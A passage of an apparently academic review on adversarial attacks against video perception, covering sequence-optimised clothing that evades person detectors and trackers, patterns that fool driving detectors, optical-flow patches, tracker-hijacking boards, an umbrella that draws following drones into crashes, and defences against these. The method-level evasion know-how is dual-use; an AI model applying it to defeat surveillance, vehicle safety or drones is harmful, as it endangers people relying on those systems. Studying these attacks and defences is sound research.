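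Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, kept Qwen3-VL's design and changed only its training. They mirrored videos or played them backwards, and rewarded the model for changing its answer when it should. For example, mirroring a video should change the answer to which way a car is driving, but not to what colour the car is. They also rewarded correct answers on the original video, which kept the model from changing its answers at random.

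Du and colleagues report that models with 4 and 8 billion parameters became more sensitive to motion and order. The improvement extended to videos with reordered segments, which the training had not included. One of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, was among the models that scored 0 on SpookyBench, so at least part of its general insensitivity to time came from its training rather than its design. But the method uses natural videos, in which a car's front and back also show which way it is driving. A model can learn to use such clues without learning to find a shape in noise.

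### Separating design from training

Researchers could test the architectural claim by generating a million noise videos and training two versions of the same model on them, one with its standard encoder and one with a layer of motion-energy filters in front of that encoder. Both would need full-resolution video, since shrinking the frames can blur the speckles, at 20 or more frames per second, since people do poorly below that rate.

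Before any training, the researchers would have to check that the models can read the words. They could make the speckles inside the letters slightly brighter, so that the word shows in a single frame, and then reduce the difference step by step. If a model fails while the word is plainly visible, the cause is compression, resizing or scoring, and the test does not measure motion perception. Current frontier models could take this version too, and the researchers would record the frame rate and resolution each one received.

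The test videos should contain words, shapes and speeds that were not in the training videos. If the standard version learned the training videos and read new words, the design would not be an obstacle. If it learned the training videos but failed on new ones, it would have memorised the noise. If only the version with motion filters succeeded, that would be strong evidence that the standard design is limited, at least at that scale of training.

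To test trained models on camouflage, researchers would need videos that fall between pure noise and ordinary footage. They could film a truck moving in front of trees, repaint it in steps from plain green to a near-perfect match, and run each clip through the model once with its frames in order and once with them shuffled. A model that detects motion should lose much of its accuracy on the shuffled clips, and the loss should grow as the paint improves. A model that only combines appearances would do about equally well on both versions and fail on both once the paint was good enough.

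## Can an adversarial pattern survive a whole video sequence?

A video model that only combines appearances across frames has no special defence against an adversarial pattern that works in nearly every frame. Most printed patterns work in far fewer frames, and a tracker with a two-second memory can keep following the wearer between detections. Someone in a patterned shirt stays untracked only if the detector fails for seconds at a time. Two research teams have designed clothing to cause failures this long.

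### Why a pattern flickers

As the wearer of a printed pattern walks, the shirt folds, the arms swing across the chest, and the body turns and grows larger in the image. Each change alters the camera's view of the pattern and shifts the detector's confidence a little. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5, a pattern holds the confidence at about 0.4, and walking shifts it by up to 0.15 either way. Detection then flickers, because the confidence keeps crossing the threshold. A pattern that holds the confidence at 0.2 could keep the person undetected through the same shifts.

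Light has a large effect too. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed simulated pedestrians in different weather. One of their patterns hid the wearer in 42 per cent of cases on a sunny day and 79 per cent on a clear night. Some of that difference comes from the detector's weaker performance at night, when it missed 31 per cent of people in ordinary clothes, compared with 6 per cent by day.

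Ordinary optimisation does little about flicker because it minimises an average over separate views, which one bad frame in a hundred hardly changes.

### Penalising the frames where detection returns

*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If L_t is the detector's confidence in frame t, the software minimises

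Σ w_t L_t, where w_t = exp(γL_t) / Σ_k exp(γL_k).

The study sets γ = 2, which gives the most weight to the frames with the highest detection confidence. If the confidence is 0.1 in nine frames and 0.9 in the tenth, the tenth gets 35 per cent of the weight, compared with 10 per cent if all frames were weighted equally. Lou and colleagues used the same kind of weighting to find a vehicle's worst viewpoints. The weighting ignores the order of the frames, so ten scattered detections count as much as ten in a row.

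Huang and colleagues made the order count. They first give each frame a score S_t, which is close to 1 if the detector's confidence is well below the threshold and close to 0 if it is well above. The loss is then

1 − Σ w_t S_t / Σ w_t, where w_t = α^(T−t) (1 + λ Σ_i S_i S_{i+1} … S_{t−1}).

T is the number of frames, and i runs from 1 to t − 1. The sum inside the brackets is the number of frames the current run of misses has lasted, because a single detection makes every product that includes it zero. The next frame's weight grows with the length of this run. With α and λ both set to 1 and a sequence of eight frames, a single detection lowers the score by 0.03 in the first frame and by 0.25 in the sixth. With a plain average, it would lower the score by 0.125 in either frame.

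Huang and colleagues trained on sequences of eight frames, which last about a third of a second at 25 frames a second, the rate of the camera in their physical tests. The loss therefore doesn't directly reward a run long enough to outlast a two-second memory, so longer runs have to come from the pattern working well in general.

### Three measures for a whole video

The clothing study scores videos with three measures. The sequence-level attack success rate (SeqASR) is the average share of frames in which the detector misses the person. A frame counts as a miss here if the confidence is below 0.3 or the box barely overlaps the person (IoU below 0.1). The non-detection rate (NDR) is the share of videos with no detection at all. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average confidence in the tenth of frames where the detector is most confident.

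In a hypothetical ten-frame video, A, the detector's confidence is 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.85, 0.40, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and its box is well placed whenever the confidence is above 0.3. In another video, B, the confidence peaks at 0.25.

| | Video A | Video B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqASR | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| CVaR (out of 100) | 85 | 25 | 55 |
| Never detected? | No | Yes | NDR 50% |

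The detector found one of the two people with high confidence, even though the SeqASR was 90 per cent, which would suggest near-invisibility. CVaR and NDR reveal this, but neither measures whether the detections occur in consecutive frames, as a tracker needs.

### Clothes that hide a walker for three seconds

In the clothing study, researchers optimised a shirt, trousers and a hat against the YOLOv3 detector. They simulated how fabrics of different weight and stiffness move on a walking body, then printed the clothes and filmed someone walking in them, indoors and outdoors, from 12 directions. They also made versions that each left out one part of the method. Each version had 48 clips, each about three seconds (180 frames) long. The last column converts the published percentages into numbers of clips.

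| Physical version | SeqASR | CVaR | Clips with no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 51.6 | 19 of 48 |
| No hat | 61.7% | 73.5 | 6 of 48 |
| No sequence-level optimisation | 71.3% | 77.0 | 2 of 48 |
| No cloth simulation | 56.6% | 84.5 | 1 of 48 |

Optimising over the sequence raised the success rate per frame by 15 percentage points and the number of clips with no detection from 2 to 19. This is the best evidence that a designer can reduce flicker on purpose. Cloth simulation had at least as large an effect, which suggests that folds and flutter cause a lot of the flicker.

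The 19 clips also show that treating frames as independent is misleading. If each frame independently had an 86.2 per cent chance of a miss, the chance of 180 misses in a row would be less than one in a hundred billion, but it happened in about two in five of the clips. The pattern seems to work almost completely from some directions and in some settings, and less well in others.

In the remaining 29 clips, the detector must have found the person in roughly 23 per cent of frames to produce the overall average. That is about 41 of 180 frames, easily enough to start a track if a dozen of them came together. The study tested detectors without a tracker, so it doesn't show how often a track would have started.

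The results also lack a figure for ordinary clothes, and the steep camera angle probably accounts for some of the misses. In simulation, the weakest rival pattern succeeded in 7 per cent of frames from 40 degrees above the horizontal but in 53 per cent from 70 degrees. The pattern alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, so the detector was probably less reliable at detecting people from above. The researchers report filming their physical clips at about 65 degrees. This weakens the claim that the clothes alone made people invisible to the detector, but it can't explain the differences between versions filmed in the same way.

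### AdvSerial on real clothes

Huang and colleagues designed a pattern to fool cameras mounted high on poles and walls. It covers about 85 per cent of the body, and they joined its repeated tiles along lines where the detector is least sensitive, so that the seams would not weaken it. They printed the pattern and filmed ten videos, five indoors with the camera 3 metres up and five outdoors at 5 metres. In each, the wearer stood, turned, swung their arms, walked, ran and crept. The table shows how often the wearer was detected by YOLOv5, the detector they used to compute the pattern. AdvReal is an earlier pattern by several of the same researchers.

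| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Creeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvReal | 14% | 23% | 52% | 57% | 42% | 12% |
| AdvSerial | 9% | 18% | 29% | 36% | 16% | 8% |

Unlike the clothing study, this one has a proper control, which makes its result convincing. The new pattern worked better than the old one in every posture. It still performed worst when the wearer was walking, which is what most people do in front of a surveillance camera. At 25 frames a second, a detection rate of 36 per cent means about nine detections a second.

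Movement helped the detector, although YOLOv5 processes one frame at a time and can't detect motion. Huang and colleagues think that swinging limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's natural shape. That explains the results for walking and arm-swinging better than the result for running. Limbs swing further in running, but the detector found a running person less than half as often as a walking one.

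The physical results and the test of the sequence loss were both measured per frame, and neither reports how long the failures lasted. Adding the sequence loss to the other parts of the method raised the success rate from 86.4 to 89.9 per cent. The clothing study gives much better evidence for training on sequences because it counted whole clips.

The researchers also filmed from all sides, and the patterns for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 almost stopped working from some angles behind the wearer. The detector could therefore start detecting a person when they turn to leave.

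### What four trackers did with the gaps

Huang and colleagues did measure how long each tracker lost the person. The table gives the longest run of frames for each.

| Tracker | Ordinary clothes | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 10 | 39 | 74 |
| ByteTrack | 8 | 17 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 6 | 6 | 8 |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack link boxes from a detector, so they fail when the detector stops producing them. AdvReal broke DeepSORT's tracks about 22 times and AdvSerial only about 5 times, but AdvSerial's longest break was nearly twice as long. A loss that penalizes interruptions in a run of missed detections should produce this pattern. A break of 74 frames would outlast even a tracker that keeps lost tracks for 60 frames.

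QDTrack, which also learns to recognise the same person from frame to frame, held up much better. Huang and colleagues credit its use of earlier frames, but the reason may be its detector. QDTrack normally runs on Faster R-CNN, and patterns computed on YOLO models often transfer badly to that detector. The evidence on transfer is confusing, because AdvSerial's success rate against Faster R-CNN is 79 per cent in one comparison, while the account of transfer between detectors gives success rates of 4 to 30 per cent for patterns computed on YOLO models.

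With SiamRPN++, someone marks the target in one frame, and the tracker searches later frames for whatever looks most like it, without using a person detector. A strange shirt doesn't hinder this search and may even help it. Huang and colleagues play this result down because surveillance systems rely on detection, but it suggests a simple countermeasure. If the detector finds a walker in a third of frames, the system has plenty of chances to start such a tracker, which could then follow the shirt through the frames where detection fails. However, every false alarm would also start a tracker.

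### A test against a detector with memory

Sparse4D-v3 locates objects in three dimensions from several car cameras and carries information forward from earlier frames. Huang and colleagues applied eight patterns to people in recorded driving scenes and measured how often it missed them:

| Pattern | Missed |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| T-SEA | 36.2% |
| AdvReal | 36.2% |
| AdvPatch | 40.5% |
| TRDPatch | 41.4% |
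| AdvTexture | 42.6% |
| NatPatch | 57.8% |
| AdvTshirt | 64.6% |
| AdvSerial | 65.8% |

The researchers conclude that combining frames filters out older, inconsistent patterns, and that AdvSerial survives because it is consistent. AdvTshirt doesn't fit this account, because it dates from 2020 and its designers did not use the new sequence loss, yet it did almost exactly as well. The table therefore gives no reason to think that training on consecutive frames made these two patterns work.

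The detector also missed more than a third of people with no pattern, so AdvSerial added about 30 percentage points to the miss rate. There was no version of Sparse4D-v3 without memory for comparison, so T-SEA and AdvReal may have failed because of the memory or because they transfer poorly to a very different detector. Huang and colleagues list strong temporal smoothing and the fusion of several frames as possible weaknesses of their method. This is a fairer reading of the evidence than their claim that the method resists temporal 3D perception.

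### Do detectors that fuse frames resist better?

Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, attacked a detector that takes four images, half a second apart, and merges their features before drawing boxes around objects in the last one. They optimised one patch to work on any driving scene and pasted it into the images, covering about 1 per cent of the area. On the nuScenes driving dataset, the detector's average precision for cars fell from 73.2 to 6.2.

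They also tried changing only some of the four images, this time with faint noise over the whole picture, and this was enough to damage detection badly. Noise in the images just before the current one did the most harm, and noise in the oldest image alone did the least. Attacking the current image alone was much weaker than attacking it together with the earlier ones. So the model did use the earlier images, but that gave an attacker more images to alter.

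Adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer anyway, recovered most of the loss. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues computed a new patch against the retrained model, the model had a precision of 61.9, and it did as well as before on clean images. But the protection was narrow. A model trained against noise had a precision of only 3.5 under the patch, and noise tailored to a single scene could still erase every detection from the retrained models.

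Pavlitskaya and colleagues also conclude that a longer history makes a detector more robust, but the figures they give for this are scores on clean images, which rose from 52 with two frames to 73 with four. Their work shows that a detector with memory can be fooled, but it doesn't show whether memory helped, because they did not test a one-frame version.

### Newer driving detectors

Many driving systems now merge their camera images into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. The detector BEVFormer keeps this map in memory and updates it as the car moves. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) inserted a traffic cone into recorded drives and optimised its colours so that BEVFormer would miss it. They then varied what the memory contained while keeping the pattern on the cone in the current image, and counted a confidence below 0.3 as a miss.

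| Cone in earlier images | Average confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.24 | 71% |
| Patterned | 0.10 | 86% |

A cone that stayed plain throughout scored 0.79, so even a memory full of good views recovered only a little of the lost confidence. A real cone would have had the pattern in every frame, so the bottom row is the realistic case.

But the pattern doesn't fool the detector equally well at every distance. In another test, with a pattern optimised at 6.5 metres, the detector's confidence in the cone was 0.07 at that distance and 0.60 at 10 metres. A car driving towards the cone would therefore detect it at first and might lose it closer up, when a tracker already had a record of it. Cui and colleagues had full access to the detectors, and they leave tests on real sensors to future work.

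Memory can also help the attacker. *ATLAS* (2026) tested detectors that use LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Detectors that combine several frames recovered better when an attacker removed points from a real object, but they were more easily fooled when the attacker added points to fake one. Systems that remember road signs show the same asymmetry. In *ATLAS*, the current frame also mattered far more than earlier ones. When the current frame was clean, the attack's success fell to about 15 per cent, even though every earlier frame in memory was still false. Earlier frames mattered more in Pavlitskaya and colleagues' camera model, so there is probably no general rule about how much a detector relies on them.

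Other studies also found these detectors vulnerable. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) degraded several bird's-eye-view detectors by inserting objects that looked consistent across cameras and frames. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), a pattern covering a vehicle lowered the detection score of one version of BEVFormer from 0.618 to 0.191. Further training on 500 examples of the camouflage brought the score back to 0.615.

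An attacker can respond to that recovery by computing a new pattern against the retrained model. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeated this cycle with YOLOv10, a single-frame detector. Each round of training helped, but the detector only partly recovered its performance against the next patches. *RESBev* (2026) describes a different defence, an add-on for bird's-eye-view models that reportedly stays stable through long runs of corrupted frames.

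### Printed patterns and altered files

Some attacks on video models alter the video file instead of camouflaging anything in the scene. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) make changes that people can barely see. They compute these changes from a freely available video foundation model, a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to particular tasks. The altered videos mislead the adapted models, including some that answer questions in words, even though the attacker knows nothing about the task.

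This attack is a serious problem for anyone who accepts video files from strangers. A truck's crew can't use it, because they would have to change every pixel of every frame after the camera recorded it, including those outside the truck, such as the sky. The attack also benefits from making the frames less consistent with one another, which a painted or printed pattern can't do because its colours are the same in every frame. Fooling a video foundation model with altered files is therefore very little evidence that a shirt or a painted truck would fool it.

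The driving experiments fall between these cases. Cui and colleagues' cone keeps one set of colours and its appearance changes realistically with the viewpoint, so it resembles a real object much more closely than Pavlitskaya and colleagues' pasted patch or noise. It still has to work after printing, which made earlier patterns much less effective.

### A trial with matched detectors

Researchers could settle much of this by filming one printed pattern and running the same clips through detectors that differ only in how many frames they use. Such detectors are practical to build. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025), giving the compact YOLOv7-tiny detector three adjacent frames instead of one raised its mean average precision by 4.4 points, though the full-sized YOLOv7 improved only marginally.

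The trial would adapt the comparison proposed for camouflaged animals. One version of the model would receive a single frame, another would receive that frame repeated five times, and a third would receive five consecutive frames. The designers should optimise the pattern against all three together. Otherwise, the version they left out would look robust merely because the pattern transferred badly to it.

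The clips should last at least 20 seconds, so that a detection failure can outlast a tracker's memory. The same person would follow the same route in the patterned clothes, in ordinary clothes and in clothes with a random pattern of the same colours. In each clip, the person would start out of view, then walk, turn and stand still. The researchers would record the share of frames missed, the longest run of misses, and the time until an ordinary tracker first followed the person. They would also need far more than 48 clips. If the detector misses the wearer throughout 40 per cent of clips, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 48 clips and 7 with 200.

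Suppose the single-frame and repeated-frame versions missed the wearer throughout 40 per cent of clips, and the version with consecutive frames did so in only 10 per cent. Fusion would then have defeated most of the attack, and running the same clips with the five frames shuffled would show whether the improvement came from motion or from the extra views. If all three versions still missed the wearer in about 40 per cent of clips, while fusion improved detection of people in ordinary clothes, the pattern would have survived. The researchers could then retrain all three versions on the patterned clothes, print a new pattern designed to fool the retrained versions, and film again.

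## Can motion estimation and tracking themselves be deceived?

If a detector uses motion, an attacker can target its estimate of that motion. Paint on a truck can change the movement that software infers from the pixels, even though the truck moves as it did before. Researchers have used patterns to corrupt optical flow, confuse trackers and draw a drone towards the person it was following. Others have built defences that check whether an object's movement is plausible, but several of these measure movement with the same camera that the pattern is designed to fool.

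### A patch that disturbs the flow around it

In 2019, Anurag Ranjan and others introduced patches that attack optical flow, and the damage can spread well outside the area the patch covers. Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2024), in *Detection Defenses*, designed patches with the same objective. If f is the flow at a pixel without the patch and f′ is the flow with it, the software minimises the average of

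(f · f′) / (|f| |f′|)

over all pixels outside the patch. The expression is 1 where the two flows point the same way and −1 where they point in opposite directions, so a perfect patch would make the whole scene appear to move backwards.

A patch can affect distant pixels because flow networks don't treat each pixel separately. A bare stretch of road has little texture to match between frames, so the network has to infer its motion partly from the surroundings, which a bold patch may dominate.

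Scheurer and colleagues pasted patches 100 pixels across into street scenes and measured how much the flow outside the patch changed. They designed a patch for each network with full access to it, and also tried a plain checkerboard. The table gives the average change in pixels for four of the seven networks:

| Flow network | Optimised patch | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.7 | 1.2 |
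| FlowNetCRobust | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| RAFT | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| FlowFormer | 0.6 | 0.4 |

FlowNetC, from 2015, failed badly. Scheurer and colleagues attribute this to its limited field of vision, which FlowNetCRobust widens. The aperture problem probably explains why a narrow view matters. If a patch has stripes 10 pixels apart, shifts of 0, 10 and 20 pixels look the same in a window that shows only stripes. A wider window also includes the patch's border, whose position matches only one of those shifts. But a repeating texture is not enough by itself to cause the failure, since the checkerboard barely disturbed even FlowNetC.

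The newer networks were hard to disturb even though the attacker knew everything about them, which is good evidence that this kind of attack doesn't work well on them. The result tells us less about camouflage, because the patch stayed at the same place in the image and the score left out the flow on the patch itself. A truck's crew would care most about the flow on the truck. An attack that made the surrounding trees seem to move might hide the truck's outline, or it might only set off a motion alarm.

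### Why removing the patch didn't help

One way to protect optical flow is to find and remove the patch first. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) darkens areas where brightness changes unusually sharply. Another defence, ILP, fills such areas with colours from around their edges.

Both filters made flow estimates less accurate when there was no attack. RAFT's average error rose from 0.63 pixels to 1.42 with LGS and 1.36 with ILP, because the filters also removed useful texture from ordinary parts of the scene. LGS initially protected FlowNetC, reducing the patch's effect from 73.7 pixels to 3.8. But when Scheurer and colleagues designed a patch with LGS in mind, the effect rose to 23.4 pixels, and a patch designed against ILP had an effect of 55.3 pixels.

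They also report that the defences made accurate networks less robust. The filters compare the brightness changes in each area with the strongest ones in the image. As a simplified example, suppose a filter alters any area that scores above 15 per cent of the maximum. If foliage scores 20 and the sharpest edge in the street scores 100, the filter damages the foliage. If a patch with an edge of 200 then appears, the foliage is at only 10 per cent of the maximum and the filter leaves it alone, so the patch improves the flow over the foliage.

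The robustness score measures how much the output changes when the patch appears, for better or worse, so this improvement counts as damage. RAFT's worse score with LGS (1.45 against 0.33) therefore doesn't show that the patch harmed it more. The case against the defences is that they increase error when there is no attack. RAFT's error more than doubled, even though it barely needed protection.

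### Giving a person the wrong identity

A tracker can mix up the identities of its targets even if every flow estimate is correct. Jia and colleagues attacked the step that links detections across frames, hijacking tracks in altered video files. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attacked the same step with a printed board.

The board makes the detector draw a false "person" box that largely overlaps the real person, and it also lowers the confidence of the real box. Suppose the tracker predicts a box of 100 by 200 pixels for person 1. The false box is 90 by 180 and lies inside the predicted one, so their overlap (IoU) is 16,200 / 20,000, or 0.81. The board has also shrunk the real box to 60 by 160, so its IoU is only 0.48. The tracker therefore matches the false box to person 1 and gives the real person a new identity.

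Long and colleagues used edited videos to test the patch on two trackers, ByteTrack and FairMOT. On the MOT17 set of street videos, the patch made ByteTrack switch identities at 79.5 per cent of the maximum rate the study defines, compared with 7.4 per cent for an older patch that attacks only the detector. Without the part of the objective that makes the boxes overlap, the new patch reached only 7.2 per cent. These results show that the linking step is vulnerable as well as the detector.

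The MOT17 figures make the attack look more effective than it is, because its designers also used MOT17 to compute the patch. On BDD100K, a set of driving videos, the switching rate was 38.8 per cent. The study's "tracking attack success rate" of 94.6 for ByteTrack on MOT17 is easy to misread, because it is the average drop in two standard tracking scores divided by the share of boxes under attack. With half the boxes under attack, those scores fell by about 47 points.

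In the physical demonstrations, a person carried a foam board 50 centimetres square with an adversarial patch on it. ByteTrack drew an extra box and changed the identity it had assigned to the person within 30 frames. In another scene, a board standing by itself was detected as a pedestrian, and the identity assigned to a real pedestrian changed when they walked behind it. Boards that were plain white or black, or that showed an ordinary picture, had no effect. No success rates were given for these demonstrations. The three patches worked only at distances between about 0.8 and 4.1 metres, generally within 15 degrees of facing the camera, so a surveillance camera on a pole would usually be too far away.

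The attack also does not hide anyone, so a system that raises an alarm for any person would still do so. But a system that counts visitors, or raises an alarm when the same person stays too long, could fail.

### Making a drone come too close

Consumer drones can follow a person at a steady distance. They typically use a tracker that, like SiamRPN++, follows a target the user has marked. If the tracker's box around the person shrinks, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had moved away.

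*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) deceives a drone's tracker with a patterned umbrella. When the person being tracked opens it towards the drone, the tracker's box shrinks onto a small part of the pattern, so the person appears to recede while standing still. This is roughly the reverse of what a cuttlefish does when it hides its approach by masking the signs of looming.

If the drone starts at distance d₀, it stops at

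d = λ r d₀,

where λ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person and r is the size of the box relative to the umbrella. If the umbrella looks as large as the person (λ = 1) and the box covers half its width, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 6. To bring it closer, r has to keep falling during the approach. Xie and colleagues therefore optimised some patterns over a series of simulated distances, so that the tracker would lock onto smaller and smaller parts.

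The study tested this design on two trackers, with full access to both. For safety, someone carried the drone forward by hand until the box was back to its original size. The drone came within half a metre in every trial of the progressive design and in no trial of the other patterns. The study also reports that every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres every time, but starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials met that condition before they began.

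Each of the three commercial drones made ten real flights. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started at 12 metres and came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. Of the two lighter drones, which normally follow at about 2 metres, the DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. The attack thus succeeded at the system level on products whose software the attackers couldn't inspect, which few physical attacks have done.

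The flights with commercial drones are weaker evidence for the optimisation. Only one umbrella worked on those drones, and it lacked the progressive design. Its pattern looked like a standing human figure, and a tracker could mistake a small picture of a person for a person far away without any adversarial effect. In the video tests, this kind of pattern scored 42.0 on a measure of how reliably it shrank the box of the tracker it was designed for, while ordinary photographs of people scored 46.3. Flights with such a photograph on the umbrella would show how much the optimisation contributed.

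### Checking whether a person moves like a person

A pedestrian whom a detector mislabels as a car still moves like a pedestrian. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a defence that checks for this mismatch between label and motion. A small neural network predicts an object's class solely from how its bounding box moves and changes shape over several frames. If the prediction disagrees with the detector's label, the system raises an alarm.

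Man and colleagues report that PercepGuard detected 96 per cent of real-world attacks with displayed and projected patches, and its reported false-alarm rate is about 5 per cent. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), by a rival team, reports a less favourable result, an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which an attack made the detector classify cars as pedestrians. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. If PercepGuard also detected 96 per cent of attacks in this test, that score would mean about a third of its alarms were false.

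The check also depends on the two classes moving differently. It should easily separate a car from a pedestrian, but it may miss a truck mislabeled as a bus, because the two move in much the same way. And if a pattern hides the truck from the detector completely, there is no bounding box to check.

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense against attacks on trackers, including ones that hide an object. The defense looks at an object's parts, such as a person's limbs, and checks whether they move together plausibly. According to Muller and colleagues, an attacker who knows about the defense needs changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier tracking attacks. That is a real obstacle to altering a video unnoticed, but it may matter much less to an attacker who can print any pattern on an umbrella.

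Xie and colleagues tested both defences on video with simulated umbrellas. They then optimised new patterns that also kept the box shaped like a person, to get past PercepGuard, or made the software see a normal human pose, to get past VOGUES. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers:

| What the drone was following | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
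| A person, no umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| A person with a plain umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Umbrella with the original attack | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Umbrella designed to evade the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard failed almost completely against the redesigned pattern, which still shrank the box about as well as before. A person's box also shrinks gradually when the person walks away from the camera, so the box's movement gives PercepGuard little evidence of an attack.

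The VOGUES result is less clear. Xie and colleagues count it as a success for the attack because the redesigned umbrella set off fewer alarms than a plain one. But the redesigned one still set off an alarm about half the time, compared with 3.7 per cent of the time for a person without an umbrella. On a dry day, an operator might reasonably treat either umbrella as suspicious. The result also depends on a reconstruction of VOGUES, since the original motion model wasn't available, and on adapting it to drones that follow a single target.

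A third defence, VisionGuard, monitors the vehicle's own movement for sudden changes. In a simulator, the attack set off no alarm at any threshold, even at thresholds where normal following did. The drone flew smoothly towards the umbrella because the tracker's error was smooth. But the test used only one attack sequence and one normal sequence, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

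### Covering the pattern in every frame

*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called Themis. It looks for a small region that produces unusually strong responses in the detector's first layer, covers that region, and runs the detector again. If covering one region changes the result and covering the others doesn't, Themis treats that region as a patch and keeps it covered.

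Running the detector several times per frame is slow, so Themis does the full search in only one frame in ten. In the other nine, it uses optical flow to estimate where the patch has moved and shifts the cover to match. The flow only has to keep the cover roughly over the patch, which is much easier than outlining a camouflaged object.

Themis, which covers suspicious regions of the image, raised the detection rate from about 4 per cent to more than 93 per cent on videos of people in adversarial T-shirts. Moving the cover with optical flow did less than 5 percentage points worse than a full search in every frame. The shirts folded and stretched as people walked, so this is good evidence that Themis works against real printed patches, at least with the old YOLOv2 detector. Covering suspicious regions seems to do little harm to the detection of ordinary objects, since the detector still found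 97.4 per cent of them in still images.

Han and colleagues also tried patches designed to avoid strong responses in the first layer. Themis's detection rate fell to 82.1 per cent, but the patches' success rate fell to 7.9 per cent, so an attacker would gain some stealth but lose most of the attack's effect. The test used only still images, so it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker also corrupted the optical flow and made the cover slip off the patch.

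Full-surface camouflage is probably a bigger problem for Themis, which searches for patches up to a fixed size. A pattern across a whole truck has no small region to remove, and covering the entire pattern would also cover the truck.

### Measuring movement with something other than the camera

PercepGuard's basic weakness is that one pattern can influence both the label and the movement of the bounding box. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) avoids this by taking the label from a camera and the movement from radar. It studies uncrewed attack boats that look like fishing boats, yachts or speedboats. A hull pattern can change the camera's label, but the radar still measures how fast the boat is approaching.

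A simple version of this idea is to raise an alarm when radar tracks a boat that the camera hasn't detected. In digital tests, hull patches hid boats from the detector in up to 29 per cent of attempts, and this alarm would cover those cases. None of the 420 patch configurations made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless. Ordinary physical disguise can cause that error, so Reifschneider also tested whether boats labelled harmless moved as such boats normally do.

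The tests joined the start of real boats' recorded journeys to simulated attack runs. A limit on closing speed (how fast the distance to the target shrinks) flagged 94 to 95 per cent of boats labelled as recreational that headed straight for the target at 15 to 20 knots. A limit on speed alone flagged 12 per cent of them. Using both limits falsely flagged 4.9 per cent of all traffic and 12.3 per cent of recreational boats.

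An attacker who knows the limits can stay below them, but a boat starting 6 nautical miles away would then need at least 31 minutes to arrive, an average closing speed of under 12 knots. The attacker therefore has to give up speed, which gives the defender more time, whereas evading PercepGuard only required redesigning a pattern. A boat that passes by and turns late can still cut the warning to about a minute. The tests also used ships' broadcast position reports instead of radar, and assumed that the system had correctly matched each track to the camera's detection. Real radar would be noisier, particularly for small boats among waves.

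On land, this approach would work best when a vehicle's movement doesn't fit its disguise. A truck disguised as a shed is exposed when it drives off, but an army truck disguised as a civilian lorry can drive like one.

Embodied Active Defense uses recurrent active viewing, in which the system chooses new viewpoints and combines the information from each. This should help against vehicle patterns that fail from some angles, such as ground level. But the attacker must not be able to influence where the camera goes. FlyTrap's progressive umbrella attack became more effective as the drone approached, so each new view increased the error.

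### Does a bold pattern make movement easier to detect?

An adversarial pattern may keep software from recognizing a truck while making the truck's movement easier to detect. This is inferred from how motion software works, not from a direct test.

Motion energy grows with the square of contrast. If an adversarial pattern has a contrast of 0.8 and plain green paint has 0.2, the pattern produces 0.64 / 0.04, or 16 times, as much motion energy. Normalisation reduces the difference. If the model divides each energy by the sum of that energy and 0.04, the pattern gives 0.64 / 0.68, or 0.94, and the plain paint gives 0.04 / 0.08, or 0.50. The pattern still has the stronger signal, but by a factor of less than two.

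Optical flow should benefit in a similar way, since it needs texture to match. RAFT and FlowFormer correctly estimated that the boldly coloured patches in Scheurer and colleagues' test were still. A truck that matches its background has less distinct texture to match, especially at its edges.

The pattern may not always make the truck easier to track. Many designers penalise fine detail, and a smooth pattern may have little contrast when the truck is far away. Repeating patterns can also produce false matches, as with the wagon-wheel effect. A plain truck on a pale road already has a clear outline, so a pattern would add little. I expect the pattern to help most when the alternative is paint that closely matches surrounding woodland.

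If the inference is right, a surveillance system could flag any large moving object it has not labeled for closer inspection, though it would also flag swaying branches.

### One truck in four finishes

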